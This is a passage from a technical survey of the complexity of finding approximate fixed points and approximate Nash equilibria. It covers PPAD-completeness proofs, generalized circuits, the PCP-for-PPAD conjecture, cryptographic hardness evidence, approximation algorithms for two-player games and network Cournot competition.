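Papadimitriou gave the reduction in three dimensions in 1994, and Chen and Deng later showed in *On the Complexity of 2D Discrete Fixed Point Problem* (2006) that two dimensions are enough. The idea is to draw the graph's paths inside a triangle as rows of doors, so that fully labelled cells occur only where a path ends. A simplified version works as follows.

The construction uses a fine grid on the triangle and gives almost every vertex the label 2. It represents a path as a strip of two neighbouring lines of vertices, with label 0 on the left and label 1 on the right. The cells between the two lines have only the labels 0 and 1, and the cells beside the strip have the label 2 and at most one other, so all three labels meet only at an end of the strip. On the bottom side of the triangle, where Sperner's condition forbids label 2, the vertices have label 0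 up to some point and label 1 after it. The strip for the known end 00…0 starts at this change, so no cell there has all three labels.

A square inside the triangle has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, spaced a few grid steps apart. Each n-bit string, read as a number v, is a node placed where row v meets column v. The strip for an arrow from v to w runs along row v to column w, then along column w to node w. Each node has at most one arrow out and one in, so no row or column carries two strips. An algorithm can label a vertex in polynomial time, even though the square is exponentially large, by finding the nearest row and column and evaluating the circuits S and P a few times.

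A strip in a row may still cross a strip in a column. In three dimensions, one can pass over the other. Chen and Deng, working in two dimensions, replace the crossing with two bends that do not touch, so the strip that arrives along the column leaves along the row, and vice versa. This can connect a start to a different end, but it does not create or remove any ends.

The eight-node instance in the previous section has the paths 0 → 5 → 3 → 6 and 2 → 7 and a cycle between 1 and 4. Its strips cross five times in this layout. The strip from node 0 follows row 0 and turns up column 5, where it meets the strip from 2 to 7. The strip from node 0 then bends onto row 2 and ends at node 7 instead of node 6, while the strip from node 2 now ends at 6. The correct answers are still 2, 6 and 7.

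The labels then determine a continuous map F. If the grid has N steps a side, then at a vertex labelled i, F lowers coordinate i by 1/N and raises each of the other two by 1/(2N), and F is linear on each cell. F maps the triangle into itself, because a vertex labelled i always has coordinate i at least 1/N. In a cell without the label j, F raises coordinate j of every point by 1/(2N). So if ε = 1/(2N), every weak ε-fixed point lies in a fully labelled cell, and its position identifies an end of a path. The Lipschitz constant of F is at most 4 for every N, and ε takes only about n bits to write.

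### The end that a path-following method reaches

In the example, Kuhn's walk would enter the strip from the bottom and finish at node 7, although the path from node 0 in the original graph ends at node 6. The reduction preserves the set of solutions, but not which solution a path-following method finds.

As with End-of-Line, finding that particular solution appears to be much harder. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2011), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke–Howson Solutions*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete to compute any of the equilibria that Lemke and Howson's algorithm can reach in a two-player game, whichever label the algorithm drops first. PSPACE, which contains NP, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They proved the same for the point at the end of a homotopy, the kind of path that Eaves's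 method follows. Finding some equilibrium of a two-player game is only PPAD-complete. *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions* extends PSPACE-completeness to the plane, where Chen and Deng's bends had been an obstacle because they change which end a walk reaches.

Unless P equals PSPACE, any polynomial-time algorithm for weak approximation would sometimes have to find different almost fixed points from the ones these methods find.

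### Small tolerances and many dimensions

Whether the reduction applies depends on the dimension d and on how fast ε shrinks. For maps with a constant Lipschitz constant and descriptions of length n, the main cases are:

| Dimension | Tolerance | Weak approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^(−n) | polynomial time, by bisection |
| any fixed d | 1/n | polynomial time, by searching a grid |
| any fixed d ≥ 2 | 2^(−n) | PPAD-complete |
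| growing with n | a small constant | PPAD-complete |

The second row follows from the error bound for fully labelled cells, which guarantees that a grid with slightly more than d(L + 1)/ε steps a side is fine enough. With d = 2, L = 4 and ε = 1/n, the grid has about 10n steps a side and 100n² cells, which an algorithm can check one by one. With ε = 2^(−n), there are about 100 · 4ⁿ cells. The construction in the triangle needs such a small ε because it packs exponentially many strips into a fixed area.

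In high dimensions, an exponentially large graph fits in the cube [0, 1]^d without exponentially thin strips, because the cube has 2^d corners and any two of them differ by 1 in some coordinate. This alone does not prove hardness for constant ε. Rubinstein's *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2015) explains why, using a construction by Chen, Deng and Teng. Their map pushes each small subcube in one of d + 1 directions: up in a single coordinate, or down in all of them. An exact fixed point needs all d + 1 directions close together. But if only the d upward directions meet, with equal weights, they raise each coordinate by just 1/d of a full push. When d is large, such a point is an almost fixed point, although it does not help locate the end of a path. The construction therefore proves hardness only when ε shrinks at least as fast as about 1/d.

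Rubinstein replaced it with the hidden pipes of Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis, which do not have this weakness, and proved PPAD-completeness for some constant ε. These results are for the cube. Shrinking a d-dimensional cube to fit into the unit simplex divides all distances by about d, so a constant tolerance ε on the cube becomes about ε/d on the simplex.

The problem is also hard for maps that barely stretch distances. Damping a map F, so that each point moves only a fraction η of the way to its image, multiplies all residuals by η, so a tolerance of ηε for the damped map corresponds to ε for F. If F has Lipschitz constant L, the damped map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + η(L − 1), which is 1.03 for L = 4 and η = 0.01. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, use this step to prove that the problem stays PPAD-hard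 when the Lipschitz constant exceeds 1 by only a constant multiple of the tolerance. They also cite an algorithm by Diakonikolas for Euclidean distance that takes time polynomial in 1/ε when the excess is a smaller multiple of ε, so the change from easy to hard happens very close to 1.

### Generalized circuits

Proofs of hardness for constant ε usually use generalized circuits, whose wires may form loops. Each node has a value between 0 and 1, and one gate determines what that value should be. A subtraction gate, for example, requires z = max(x − y, 0). The problem ε-GCircuit is to find values that satisfy every gate up to an error of ε.

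ε-GCircuit is weak approximation in another form. Let F be the function that replaces each node's value with the value its gate computes from the current inputs. If all gates are arithmetic, the solutions of ε-GCircuit are exactly the points that F moves by at most ε. A comparison gate with inputs x and y outputs roughly 1 if x is smaller than y by more than ε, and roughly 0 if x is larger by more than ε. Its output is unconstrained in between, so a continuous function with a Lipschitz constant of about 1/ε can replace the jump. The dimension of the resulting fixed-point problem is the number of nodes.

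Rubinstein's theorem established hardness for some constant ε but left its value unknown, and it was probably tiny. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) point out in *PURE-CIRCUIT* that an efficient algorithm with an error of 0.001 therefore remained possible, and would be good enough for most practical purposes. To find explicit constants, they introduced a problem that has no ε.

In Pure-Circuit, a node has the value 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ stands for anything that is not a clean bit. There are three kinds of gate:

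- NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If its input is ⊥, its output can be anything.
- OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, even if the other is ⊥, and 0 if both inputs are 0. Otherwise its output can be anything.
- PURIFY has two outputs. It copies a clean bit to both. If its input is ⊥, at least one output must be a clean bit.

Some circuits, such as three NOT gates in a loop, would have no solution if nodes could not take the value ⊥. If there were no PURIFY gates, setting every node to ⊥ would solve every circuit. Suppose that a PURIFY gate has input u and outputs v and w, and a NOT gate has input v and output u. If u were 0 or 1, PURIFY would give v the same value and NOT would then give u the opposite value. So u is ⊥. Then v must be ⊥ too, since NOT would otherwise make u 0 or 1. At least one output of PURIFY must be 0 or 1, so w is.

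Deligkas and colleagues prove that Pure-Circuit is PPAD-complete by reducing a high-dimensional version of Sperner's problem to it. The circuit stores a grid point, computes its label and feeds the result back so that the values can be consistent only at a solution. Because the stored point may contain ⊥, which would corrupt the computation, a tree of PURIFY gates produces many copies of it, most of which contain only 0s and 1s. The feedback combines the labels of all copies, and the few bad ones do no harm because OR outputs 1 when one input is 1, even if the other is ⊥. Without this property of OR, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

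The reduction from Pure-Circuit to ε-GCircuit treats values up to ε as 0, values from 1 − ε as 1 and everything between as ⊥. Deligkas and colleagues used it to prove hardness for every ε below 0.1. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) showed that ε-GCircuit is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant ε from 1/6 upwards. Their hardness proof builds PURIFY from twelve ordinary gates, which work together correctly only if ε is below 1/6. At ε = 1/6, their algorithm uses only the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6.

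An algorithm for one ε does not automatically work for a larger one, because a larger tolerance also makes more inputs count as clean bits. For example, a NOT gate with input 0.18 and output 0.5 is satisfied for ε = 1/6, where 0.18 does not yet count as 0. For ε = 0.2 it does count as 0, so the output must be at least 0.8. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos therefore treat larger tolerances separately. For ε ≥ 1/2, setting every node to 1/2 is a solution. Their algorithm relies on the specific gates of a generalized circuit, so it does not find almost fixed points of arbitrary maps on the cube at ε = 1/6.

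### Letting some coordinates fail

A weak ε-fixed point must be almost fixed in every coordinate. A relaxed version lets a small fraction of the coordinates move by any amount. For circuits, the corresponding problem is (ε, δ)-GCircuit, where the task is to find values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates up to an error of ε. In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) conjectured that for some positive constants ε and δ, this problem is still as hard as End-of-Line, through a reduction that makes instances only slightly longer. Later papers often use a version that allows any polynomial-time reduction and call it the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

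A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is one that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen positions. If an assignment violates more than 1 per cent of a circuit's gates, a checker who tests 100 random gates misses every violation with a probability of at most about 37 per cent, however large the circuit is. An assignment that violates only one gate in a large circuit would usually pass.

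The stronger statement is useful for studying markets. In a Hylland–Zeckhauser market, people receive equal amounts of artificial money and buy probabilities of getting goods, such as places in schools. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria*, explain that small deviations from each buyer's best purchase can add up. If every buyer spends a fraction ε of the budget on unwanted goods, together they can take a fraction of about ε of all goods off the market. If the market simulates a circuit, some gates then fail completely, so the proof needs hardness of (ε, δ)-GCircuit rather than ε-GCircuit. Under the conjecture, Braverman and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium with a small constant error is PPAD-hard. They prove hardness without the conjecture when buyers may not take goods that have a positive price and no value to them.

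*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an approximate equilibrium is hard even when buyers value every good at 0, a or 1, for any fixed fraction a. With N buyers, the problem is PPAD-complete for errors on the order of 1/N, and under the conjecture it is PPAD-hard for a constant error. If each buyer assigns only two values to the goods, an earlier algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

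The conjecture also appears in work on correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends a strategy to each player and no player gains by disobeying. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) connects these equilibria with fixed sets. A fixed set of a map f is a finite set of points, each of which is a weighted average of images of points in the set. A fixed set with one point is a fixed point. Finding an approximate fixed set is easy if the set may be large, since applying f repeatedly and collecting about 1/ε points produces one. The problem becomes PPAD-hard when the number of points is limited to a fixed power of d and the tolerance is a small enough power of 1/d.

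From this, Anagnostides and colleagues derive hardness for games with a constant number of players whose strategy sets are polytopes, again with a limit on the number of strategy profiles in the answer. They need no further assumption for exponentially small errors, but use the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture for polynomially small ones. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) similarly uses the Pure-Circuit form of the conjecture to extend hardness from polynomially small errors to constant ones.

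The problem becomes easy if too many gates may fail. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos solve (ε, δ)-GCircuit in polynomial time for every constant ε > 0 and δ above 1/5. For Pure-Circuit instances in which every node feeds exactly one gate, the corresponding limit is 1/8. Neither bound affects the conjecture for small δ. In autumn 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof of the conjecture's original, stronger form. If that proof is correct, the theorems above hold without the extra condition, though Panageas et al. and Anagnostides et al. still include that condition in theirs. Even a correct proof would not show that PPAD differs from P, and if the two were equal, all these problems would be easy.

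### Is PPAD different from P?

All the evidence that some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm is indirect, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

Babichenko and colleagues cite black-box bounds as evidence for the common view that End-of-Line takes exponential time. These bounds rule out fast algorithms that only evaluate the circuits S and P, such as following a path, but not algorithms that examine how the circuits are built.

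Another reason to doubt that PPAD-complete problems have fast algorithms is that many people have looked for one without success. These problems come from game theory, economics and topology, and an efficient method for any one of them would solve all the others. Decades of failure are still evidence, but weaker evidence than before, because on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, some of which had resisted experts for decades. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that none of them brings P versus NP closer to a resolution. None can therefore contain a proof that PPAD differs from P, since that would imply that P differs from NP. This does not rule out a fast algorithm for PPAD, which would not settle P versus NP. But Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, writing after OpenAI announced its proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, still treat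 the equality of PPAD and P as an open possibility.

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI also announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026 and released a manuscript and a formalization in the proof checker Lean. The hypothesis states that satisfiability of formulas with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number n of variables. Babichenko and colleagues had modelled a PPAD hypothesis on this one, which states that End-of-Line with n-bit strings and circuits of nearly linear size takes time 2ⁿ, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The test for a correct solution to End-of-Line can be written as a formula of nearly linear size, so a satisfiability algorithm with a running time of 2^(n^0.9), for example, would refute the PPAD hypothesis too. An algorithm that saved only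 a logarithmic factor in the exponent would not. Both running times are far from polynomial, so neither algorithm would show that End-of-Line can be solved in polynomial time.

### Hard instances from cryptography

Cryptography supplies instances of End-of-Line that an algorithm could solve quickly only by breaking an assumption that people have studied for other reasons. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists more than ten ways to derive the hardness of End-of-Line from such assumptions. Most of them turn a long computation into a path.

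A typical computation is iterated squaring, which starts with a number x and squares it T times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number M. Without the prime factors of M, which allow a shortcut, the only known method is to do the squarings one after another, and T can be exponentially large. Each intermediate result becomes a node of the graph, together with its position t and a short proof that it is the t-th result. The successor circuit squares once more and updates the proof, and a standard technique for running computations backwards supplies the predecessors. Strings without a valid proof become isolated nodes. The other end of the path contains the final result, so a fast algorithm for End-of-Line would find that result without doing the T squarings.

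The short proofs must be hard to forge. Forged proofs would create false nodes in the graph, and an algorithm might return one of these instead of the true end. The earliest derivations, from 2015 and 2016, relied on program obfuscation, a very strong tool that hides how a program works. In 2022 Bitansky and colleagues needed only iterated squaring and the hardness of Learning with Errors, a lattice problem that asks for a secret vector, given many random linear equations modulo a number q, each with a small error. In 2026 Choudhuri derived hard instances from another lattice problem, Short Integer Solution, which asks for a short nonzero integer vector that solves a system of random linear equations modulo q. Other derivations use the Diffie–Hellman problem, which concerns powers in a group.

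Batziou and colleagues add that these derivations also apply to a smaller class inside PPAD, in which the graph should consist of a single path and each node has a number that increases along it. The hardness therefore does not depend on having many paths. The assumptions all imply that P and NP differ, and they are stronger than the conclusion they are used to support. Their variety makes them useful evidence, because refuting one would leave intact the derivations that do not use it. A polynomial-time algorithm for weak approximation would show that every derivation rests on a false assumption.

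Quantum algorithms weaken this evidence only in part. A quantum computer could factor M and shorten the squarings, so the 2022 derivation provides little evidence about whether quantum computers can solve PPAD problems. It is still evidence against classical polynomial-time algorithms. Because P is defined by classical algorithms, a quantum algorithm for lattice problems would not put PPAD in P either. If that algorithm also needed lattices with additional algebraic structure, it would not even solve the standard forms of Learning with Errors or Short Integer Solution, where the equations have random coefficients without such structure.

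## From almost fixed points to approximate Nash equilibria

A weak fixed point of the function that Nash used to prove that equilibria exist is a strategy profile in which no player can gain much by switching strategies. Scarf's and Kuhn's methods therefore find approximate equilibria, and the PPAD results apply to games.

### Nash's function

Nash's function treats every player in the same way, so we can write it down for one of them. Let x be a strategy profile, and let x_j be the probability with which this player uses the pure strategy j. The gain g_j is the amount by which the player's expected payoff would rise after a switch to j, with everyone else's strategy unchanged. It is negative if the payoff would fall. Let φ_j be the larger of 0 and g_j, and let S be the sum of the φ_j over all of the player's pure strategies. Then

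F(x)_j = (x_j + φ_j) / (1 + S).

The function adds each positive gain to the probability of its strategy. This raises the sum of the probabilities from 1 to 1 + S, and dividing by 1 + S brings it back to 1.

In an equilibrium no gain is positive, so F(x) = x. For the converse, suppose x is a fixed point. A player's current payoff is the average of the pure strategies' payoffs weighted by the probabilities x_j, so the gains average to 0 under the same weights. The player must therefore use some strategy k whose gain is not positive. F changes the probability of k from x_k to x_k/(1 + S). Since x is a fixed point, S must be 0, so no switch helps this player. The same holds for all players, so x is an equilibrium.

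Take matching pennies with payoffs 1 and −1. Suppose that the first player shows heads with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. The second player, who wins when the coins differ, expects −0.2 from heads, 0.2 from tails and 0 from the current mixture. The only positive gain is 0.2, for tails, and F changes the second player's strategy from (0.5, 0.5) to

(0.5/1.2, 0.7/1.2), or about (0.417, 0.583).

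The first player expects 0 from either face, so F leaves the first player's strategy alone. The residual is about 0.083.

Applying F repeatedly does not lead to the equilibrium, where both players choose heads with probability 0.5. Their probabilities of heads go from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.417), (0.5, 0.357) and (0.389, 0.357). Near the equilibrium, each application multiplies the Euclidean distance from it by about √2. Etessami and Yannakakis describe Nash's functions as polynomially continuous and polynomially computable, but not contracting.

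### Small gains give a small residual

An ε-Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. The profile in the example is a 0.2-Nash equilibrium. The value of ε depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 leaves the exact equilibria unchanged but makes the example profile a 2-Nash equilibrium. Chen, Deng and Teng, in *Computing Nash Equilibria*, therefore consider only games with payoffs in a fixed range. Most later papers use the range from 0 to 1.

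Proposition 3 in Etessami and Yannakakis states that computing an ε-Nash equilibrium and computing a weak fixed point of Nash's function are equivalent in polynomial time. One half of the proof is short. Let n be the largest number of pure strategies that any player has. Multiplying the formula for F by 1 + S and rearranging gives

F(x)_j − x_j = φ_j − F(x)_j · S.

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, every φ_j is at most ε, and S is at most nε. Both terms on the right then lie between 0 and nε, so they differ by at most nε. If ε = ε′/(n + 1), then nε < ε′, so every ε′/(n + 1)-Nash equilibrium is a weak ε′-fixed point.

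### A small residual gives small gains

The other half needs a much smaller tolerance. Let M be the largest difference between the highest and the lowest payoff of any one player, and let c = 1 + M. For ε at most 1, Etessami and Yannakakis set

ε′ = ε² / (4c²n³)

and prove that every weak ε′-fixed point is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

Suppose that x has a residual below ε′. Subtracting x_j from the formula for F gives

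F(x)_j − x_j = (φ_j − x_j S) / (1 + S).

No gain exceeds M, so 1 + S is at most 1 + nM, which is at most nc. Hence, for every strategy j,

|φ_j − x_j S| < ε′nc = ε² / (4cn²).

If some strategy k whose gain is not positive has probability at least ε/(4cn²), then φ_k = 0 and the inequality becomes x_k S < ε²/(4cn²). Hence S < ε, so every gain is below ε.

Otherwise all these strategies have probabilities below ε/(4cn²). There are at most n of them and each loses at most M, so their probability-weighted losses add up to less than ε/(4n). The weighted gains of the other strategies equal these losses in total, so they also add up to less than ε/(4n). Let m be the strategy with the largest gain.

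- If x_m is at least 1/(2n), then φ_m is at most 2n times x_m φ_m, which is less than ε/2.
- If x_m is below 1/(2n), then x_m S is at most φ_m/2, because S is at most nφ_m. So φ_m/2 is less than ε²/(4cn²), and φ_m is again less than ε.

If each player has two strategies, payoffs are between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, then n = 2, c = 2, and ε′ = 0.01/128, or about 0.00008.

The square of ε is unavoidable. Suppose one strategy always pays 1, another always pays 0, and a player uses the bad one with probability p. The player can gain p by switching to the good strategy. But F lowers the probability of the bad strategy only from p to p/(1 + p), so the residual is p²/(1 + p). For p = 0.1, the player can gain 0.1, while the residual is about 0.009. The value 0.00008 is more than a hundred times smaller than this example requires, so the constants in the proof may be far from the best possible.

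The same example shows the difference between two notions of approximate equilibrium. In a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium, every strategy that a player uses with positive probability must have an expected payoff within ε of the best reply's. The player in the example uses a strategy whose payoff is 1 less than the best reply's, so the profile is not well supported for any ε below 1. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that the problems of finding the two kinds of equilibrium are nevertheless polynomial-time equivalent, with a suitable change of ε.

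### Scarf, Kuhn and PPAD

We can now find an ε-Nash equilibrium by running Scarf's or Kuhn's method on Nash's function with tolerance ε′. The strategy profiles form a product of simplices, which we can enclose in a single simplex or cube, as with any other polytope.

For two players with two strategies each, the profiles already form a square. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Nash's function has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 3 there. With Kuhn's labels for a cube, the residual is at most (L + 1)δ, so for ε = 0.1 a grid with slightly more than 51,200 steps a side, or about 2.6 billion squares, is fine enough. This method is impractical for so small a game, but the same steps work for any number of players and strategies.

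Since ε′ takes about 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2 log₂ c + 3 log₂ n + 2 bits to write, the reduction runs in polynomial time even when ε is exponentially small. Nash's functions satisfy both conditions of the general membership theorem for weak approximation, so computing an ε-Nash equilibrium is in PPAD. An ε-Nash equilibrium need not be near an actual equilibrium.

### Games that do arithmetic

In 2006 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a four-player game is PPAD-complete when ε is exponentially small. The problem is therefore as hard as any in PPAD, even though an algorithm for games could, in principle, exploit the special form of Nash's functions.

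Their proof turns a fixed-point problem in three dimensions into a game with many players, each of whom interacts with at most three others. Every player has two strategies, 0 and 1, and the probability of playing 1 represents a number. Small groups of players perform the arithmetic needed to evaluate the map.

Babichenko and colleagues describe a group of three players that multiplies by a constant ζ. Player v₁ holds the input, v₂ holds the output, and w compares them. If w plays 0, w receives ζ whenever v₁ plays 1. If w plays 1, w receives 1 whenever v₂ plays 1. Player v₂ receives 1 for choosing differently from w.

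Let a and b be the probabilities with which v₁ and v₂ play 1, and suppose that ζa is at most 1. If b were greater than ζa, w would play 1 and v₂ would respond with 0, so b would be 0, a contradiction. If b were less than ζa, w would play 0 and v₂ would respond with 1, so b would be 1, which is also impossible. So b equals ζa in equilibrium, and with ζ = 1/2 the output is half the input. Similar groups of players add, subtract and compare, and connecting the groups in a loop forces the numbers to form a fixed point.

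The last step compresses the game into one with four large players. It colours the many small players, and each large player chooses strategies for all the small players of one colour.

Two teams soon extended the result to three players, and Chen and Deng then proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete too. Two-player games had seemed more likely to be easy, because they always have rational equilibria and the colouring step fails for them. Papadimitriou had named finding a two-player equilibrium and factoring integers as the clearest examples of problems that might or might not be in P.

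These proofs require exponentially small errors because their grids have only two or three dimensions. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) instead uses a grid with n dimensions and eight points per side, which has 8ⁿ points but needs only three bits per coordinate. It proves that finding an n^(−c)-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with n strategies each is PPAD-complete for every constant c > 0. Therefore, no algorithm can find an ε-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε unless PPAD equals P.

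Adding random noise to the payoffs does not help either. If we change every payoff by at most σ, each gain changes by at most 2σ, so an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-Nash equilibrium of the original one. So if any algorithm, including Lemke and Howson's, solved noisy games in expected time polynomial in n and 1/σ, it would solve every problem in PPAD in randomized polynomial time.

### Two players and a constant error

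For constant ε, the two-player problem is easier. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found an algorithm that runs in time n^O(log n/ε²), which is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only as log n.

The argument starts from an exact equilibrium, and each player draws on the order of (log n)/ε² pure strategies at random from their mixed strategy. Playing the drawn strategies equally often gives nearly the same expected payoffs as the original mixture. With positive probability this holds for all pure strategies at once, so some pair of short lists gives an ε-Nash equilibrium. The algorithm can find such a pair without the exact equilibrium by trying all pairs of short lists.

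Babichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem is unlikely to be PPAD-hard for constant ε, because if it were, End-of-Line would also have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. They give a different kind of evidence that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's running time is close to the best possible. They take a game with two sides of m small players, where each small player has two strategies and at most three neighbours on the other side. Two large players each control one side, which is divided into about √m blocks of about √m small players. A large player's pure strategy consists of one block and a strategy for every small player in it.

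The payoffs come from the pairs of neighbours in the two chosen blocks. The large players also play hide-and-seek with the blocks, which forces them to choose all blocks about equally often. Each large player has roughly N = 2^√m pure strategies. If solving the original game takes time 2^m, solving the two-player game takes about N^(log₂ N), since (2^√m)^√m = 2^m.

A few small players may end up with bad strategies in this construction, so the original game must stay hard even when a small fraction of its players ignore their incentives. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, stated for games, is that this kind of hardness holds. The reduction to the original game must also be short, because the final bound would be trivial if the reduction squared the length of the instance. As Panageas and colleagues note, the original form of the conjecture includes such a short reduction. OpenAI's proof covers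 this form.

In 2016, Rubinstein proved a quasi-polynomial lower bound without the PCP conjecture, assuming only that End-of-Line takes exponential time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, point out that the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude do not contradict this assumption, because the new satisfiability algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) uses both assumptions to prove a lower bound that also nearly matches the known algorithm in its dependence on ε.

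### How large an error makes the problem easy

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every profile is a 1-Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found a simple algorithm that guarantees an error of 1/2:

1. Choose any strategy x for the first player.
2. Find a best reply y of the second player to x.
3. Find a best reply z of the first player to y.
4. Let the first player mix x and z equally, and let the second player play y.

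The first player uses a best reply half of the time and loses at most 1 the rest of the time, compared with a best reply. The second player plays a best reply to x, which the first player uses half of the time, and also loses at most 1 otherwise. So neither player can gain more than 1/2 by changing strategy. In matching pennies with payoffs 0 and 1, starting from heads, the second player plays tails and the first plays heads and tails with equal probability. The first player can then gain exactly 1/2 by always playing tails.

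Further work lowered the guarantee to about 0.382, 0.364 and then 0.3393. Tsaknakis and Spirakis reached 0.3393 by reducing the larger of the two players' possible gains step by step until no small change helped, then building a better profile from the result. Fifteen years later, Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis refined this method to reach 1/3. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, lowered the guarantee to about 0.30954 by adding new ways of mixing strategies. OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee. All the guarantees from 0.3393 on include an extra error δ, which can be as small as desired. For symmetric games, in which the players have the same strategies and interchangeable roles, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix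 Games* (2026) reaches 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

For two-player games with n strategies each, the results are therefore as follows:

| Error ε | Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| n^(−c), for any constant c > 0 | PPAD-complete |
| a sufficiently small constant | quasi-polynomial time, close to optimal if End-of-Line takes exponential time |
| any constant above about 0.30954 | polynomial time |

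Nobody knows where between the last two rows the problem becomes easy.

The known guarantees get worse with more players. For k players, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a (1 − 1/k)-approximate Nash equilibrium, and the guarantees of improved algorithms also approach 1 as k grows. Deng and colleagues prove that, if End-of-Line takes exponential time, no single constant below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players.

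The reduction turns a given game into one with more players, who each name a sequence of strategy profiles for the original game. A filter repeatedly penalizes sequences with low scores, and only players whose sequences are never penalized receive a payoff of 1, so the average payoff is tiny. Unless the players' choices reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, each player could switch to a sequence that almost certainly avoids a penalty. The players could then gain nearly 1 on average, far more than the permitted error.

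### Competing firms

Researchers still use Etessami and Yannakakis's framework to show that new equilibrium problems are in PPAD. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) uses a version of the framework for piecewise linear maps to show this for equilibria in which every player uses all of their best replies. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi use weak approximation itself for network Cournot competition, in which firms decide how much to sell in each market they can reach.

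Each firm has a limited total capacity, and the price in a market depends on the total supply there. Since the strategies are quantities rather than probabilities, Nash's function does not apply. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi instead use a map that adds each firm's marginal profits (the rates at which its profit changes as it sells more in each market) to its quantities, then moves the result to the nearest point that the firm's capacity allows. Each firm's profit is a concave function of its own quantities, so the fixed points are exactly the equilibria.

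Suppose two firms with no costs sell in the same market, where the price is 1 minus total supply, and each can sell at most 1. If they sell q₁ and q₂, the first firm's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂) and its marginal profit is 1 − 2q₁ − q₂. The map replaces both quantities with 1 − q₁ − q₂, or with 0 if this is negative. Its only fixed point is (1/3, 1/3). It sends (0.3, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.4), so the residual there is 0.1. The best reply to 0.3 is 0.35, which would raise a firm's profit from 0.12 to 0.1225.

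The map is polynomially computable, and its Lipschitz constant has polynomially many bits, so finding a weak fixed point is in PPAD. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi then bound what any firm can gain:

gain ≤ d(2D + dG) · residual.

Here d is the total number of quantities, D is an upper bound on every firm's capacity, and G is an upper bound on the size of every marginal profit. In the example, d = 2, D = 1 and G = 2, so the factor is 12. A residual of 0.1/12, or about 0.008, is enough to keep gains below 0.1. This tolerance shrinks in proportion to ε, not ε² as for Nash's function.

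The answer must also be short and easy to check. The proof therefore requires a residual of at most half the permitted size, then rounds the quantities down so that no firm exceeds its capacity. In the example, rounding to multiples of 1/4096 is fine enough. A firm has infinitely many deviations, so comparing a few pure strategies does not show whether it can gain more than ε. If each firm serves a bounded number of markets and the price curves have bounded degree, an algorithm from real algebra can decide this in polynomial time.

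Membership in PPAD does not make every case hard. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi determine where the hardness begins when all firms in a market face the same concave price curve, a polynomial in total supply, and have convex quadratic costs:

| Degree of the price curve | Polynomial time | PPAD-hard for some constant error |
|---|---|---|
| at most 3 | any number of firms per market | no case |
| 4 | up to 3 firms | 4 or more |
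| 5 | up to 2 firms | 3 or more |
| 6 or more | 1 firm | 2 or more |

In the polynomial-time cases, the price curve cannot bend sharply enough to break monotonicity, the property that when the firms' quantities change, their marginal profits on balance change in the opposite direction. An ellipsoid method can therefore find an equilibrium. Beyond the threshold, chains of firms can amplify one firm's influence on another while keeping the reverse influence small. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi use these chains to imitate games with two strategies per player, for which Deligkas and colleagues had proved that even a 1/20-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find.

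## Approximating an actual equilibrium

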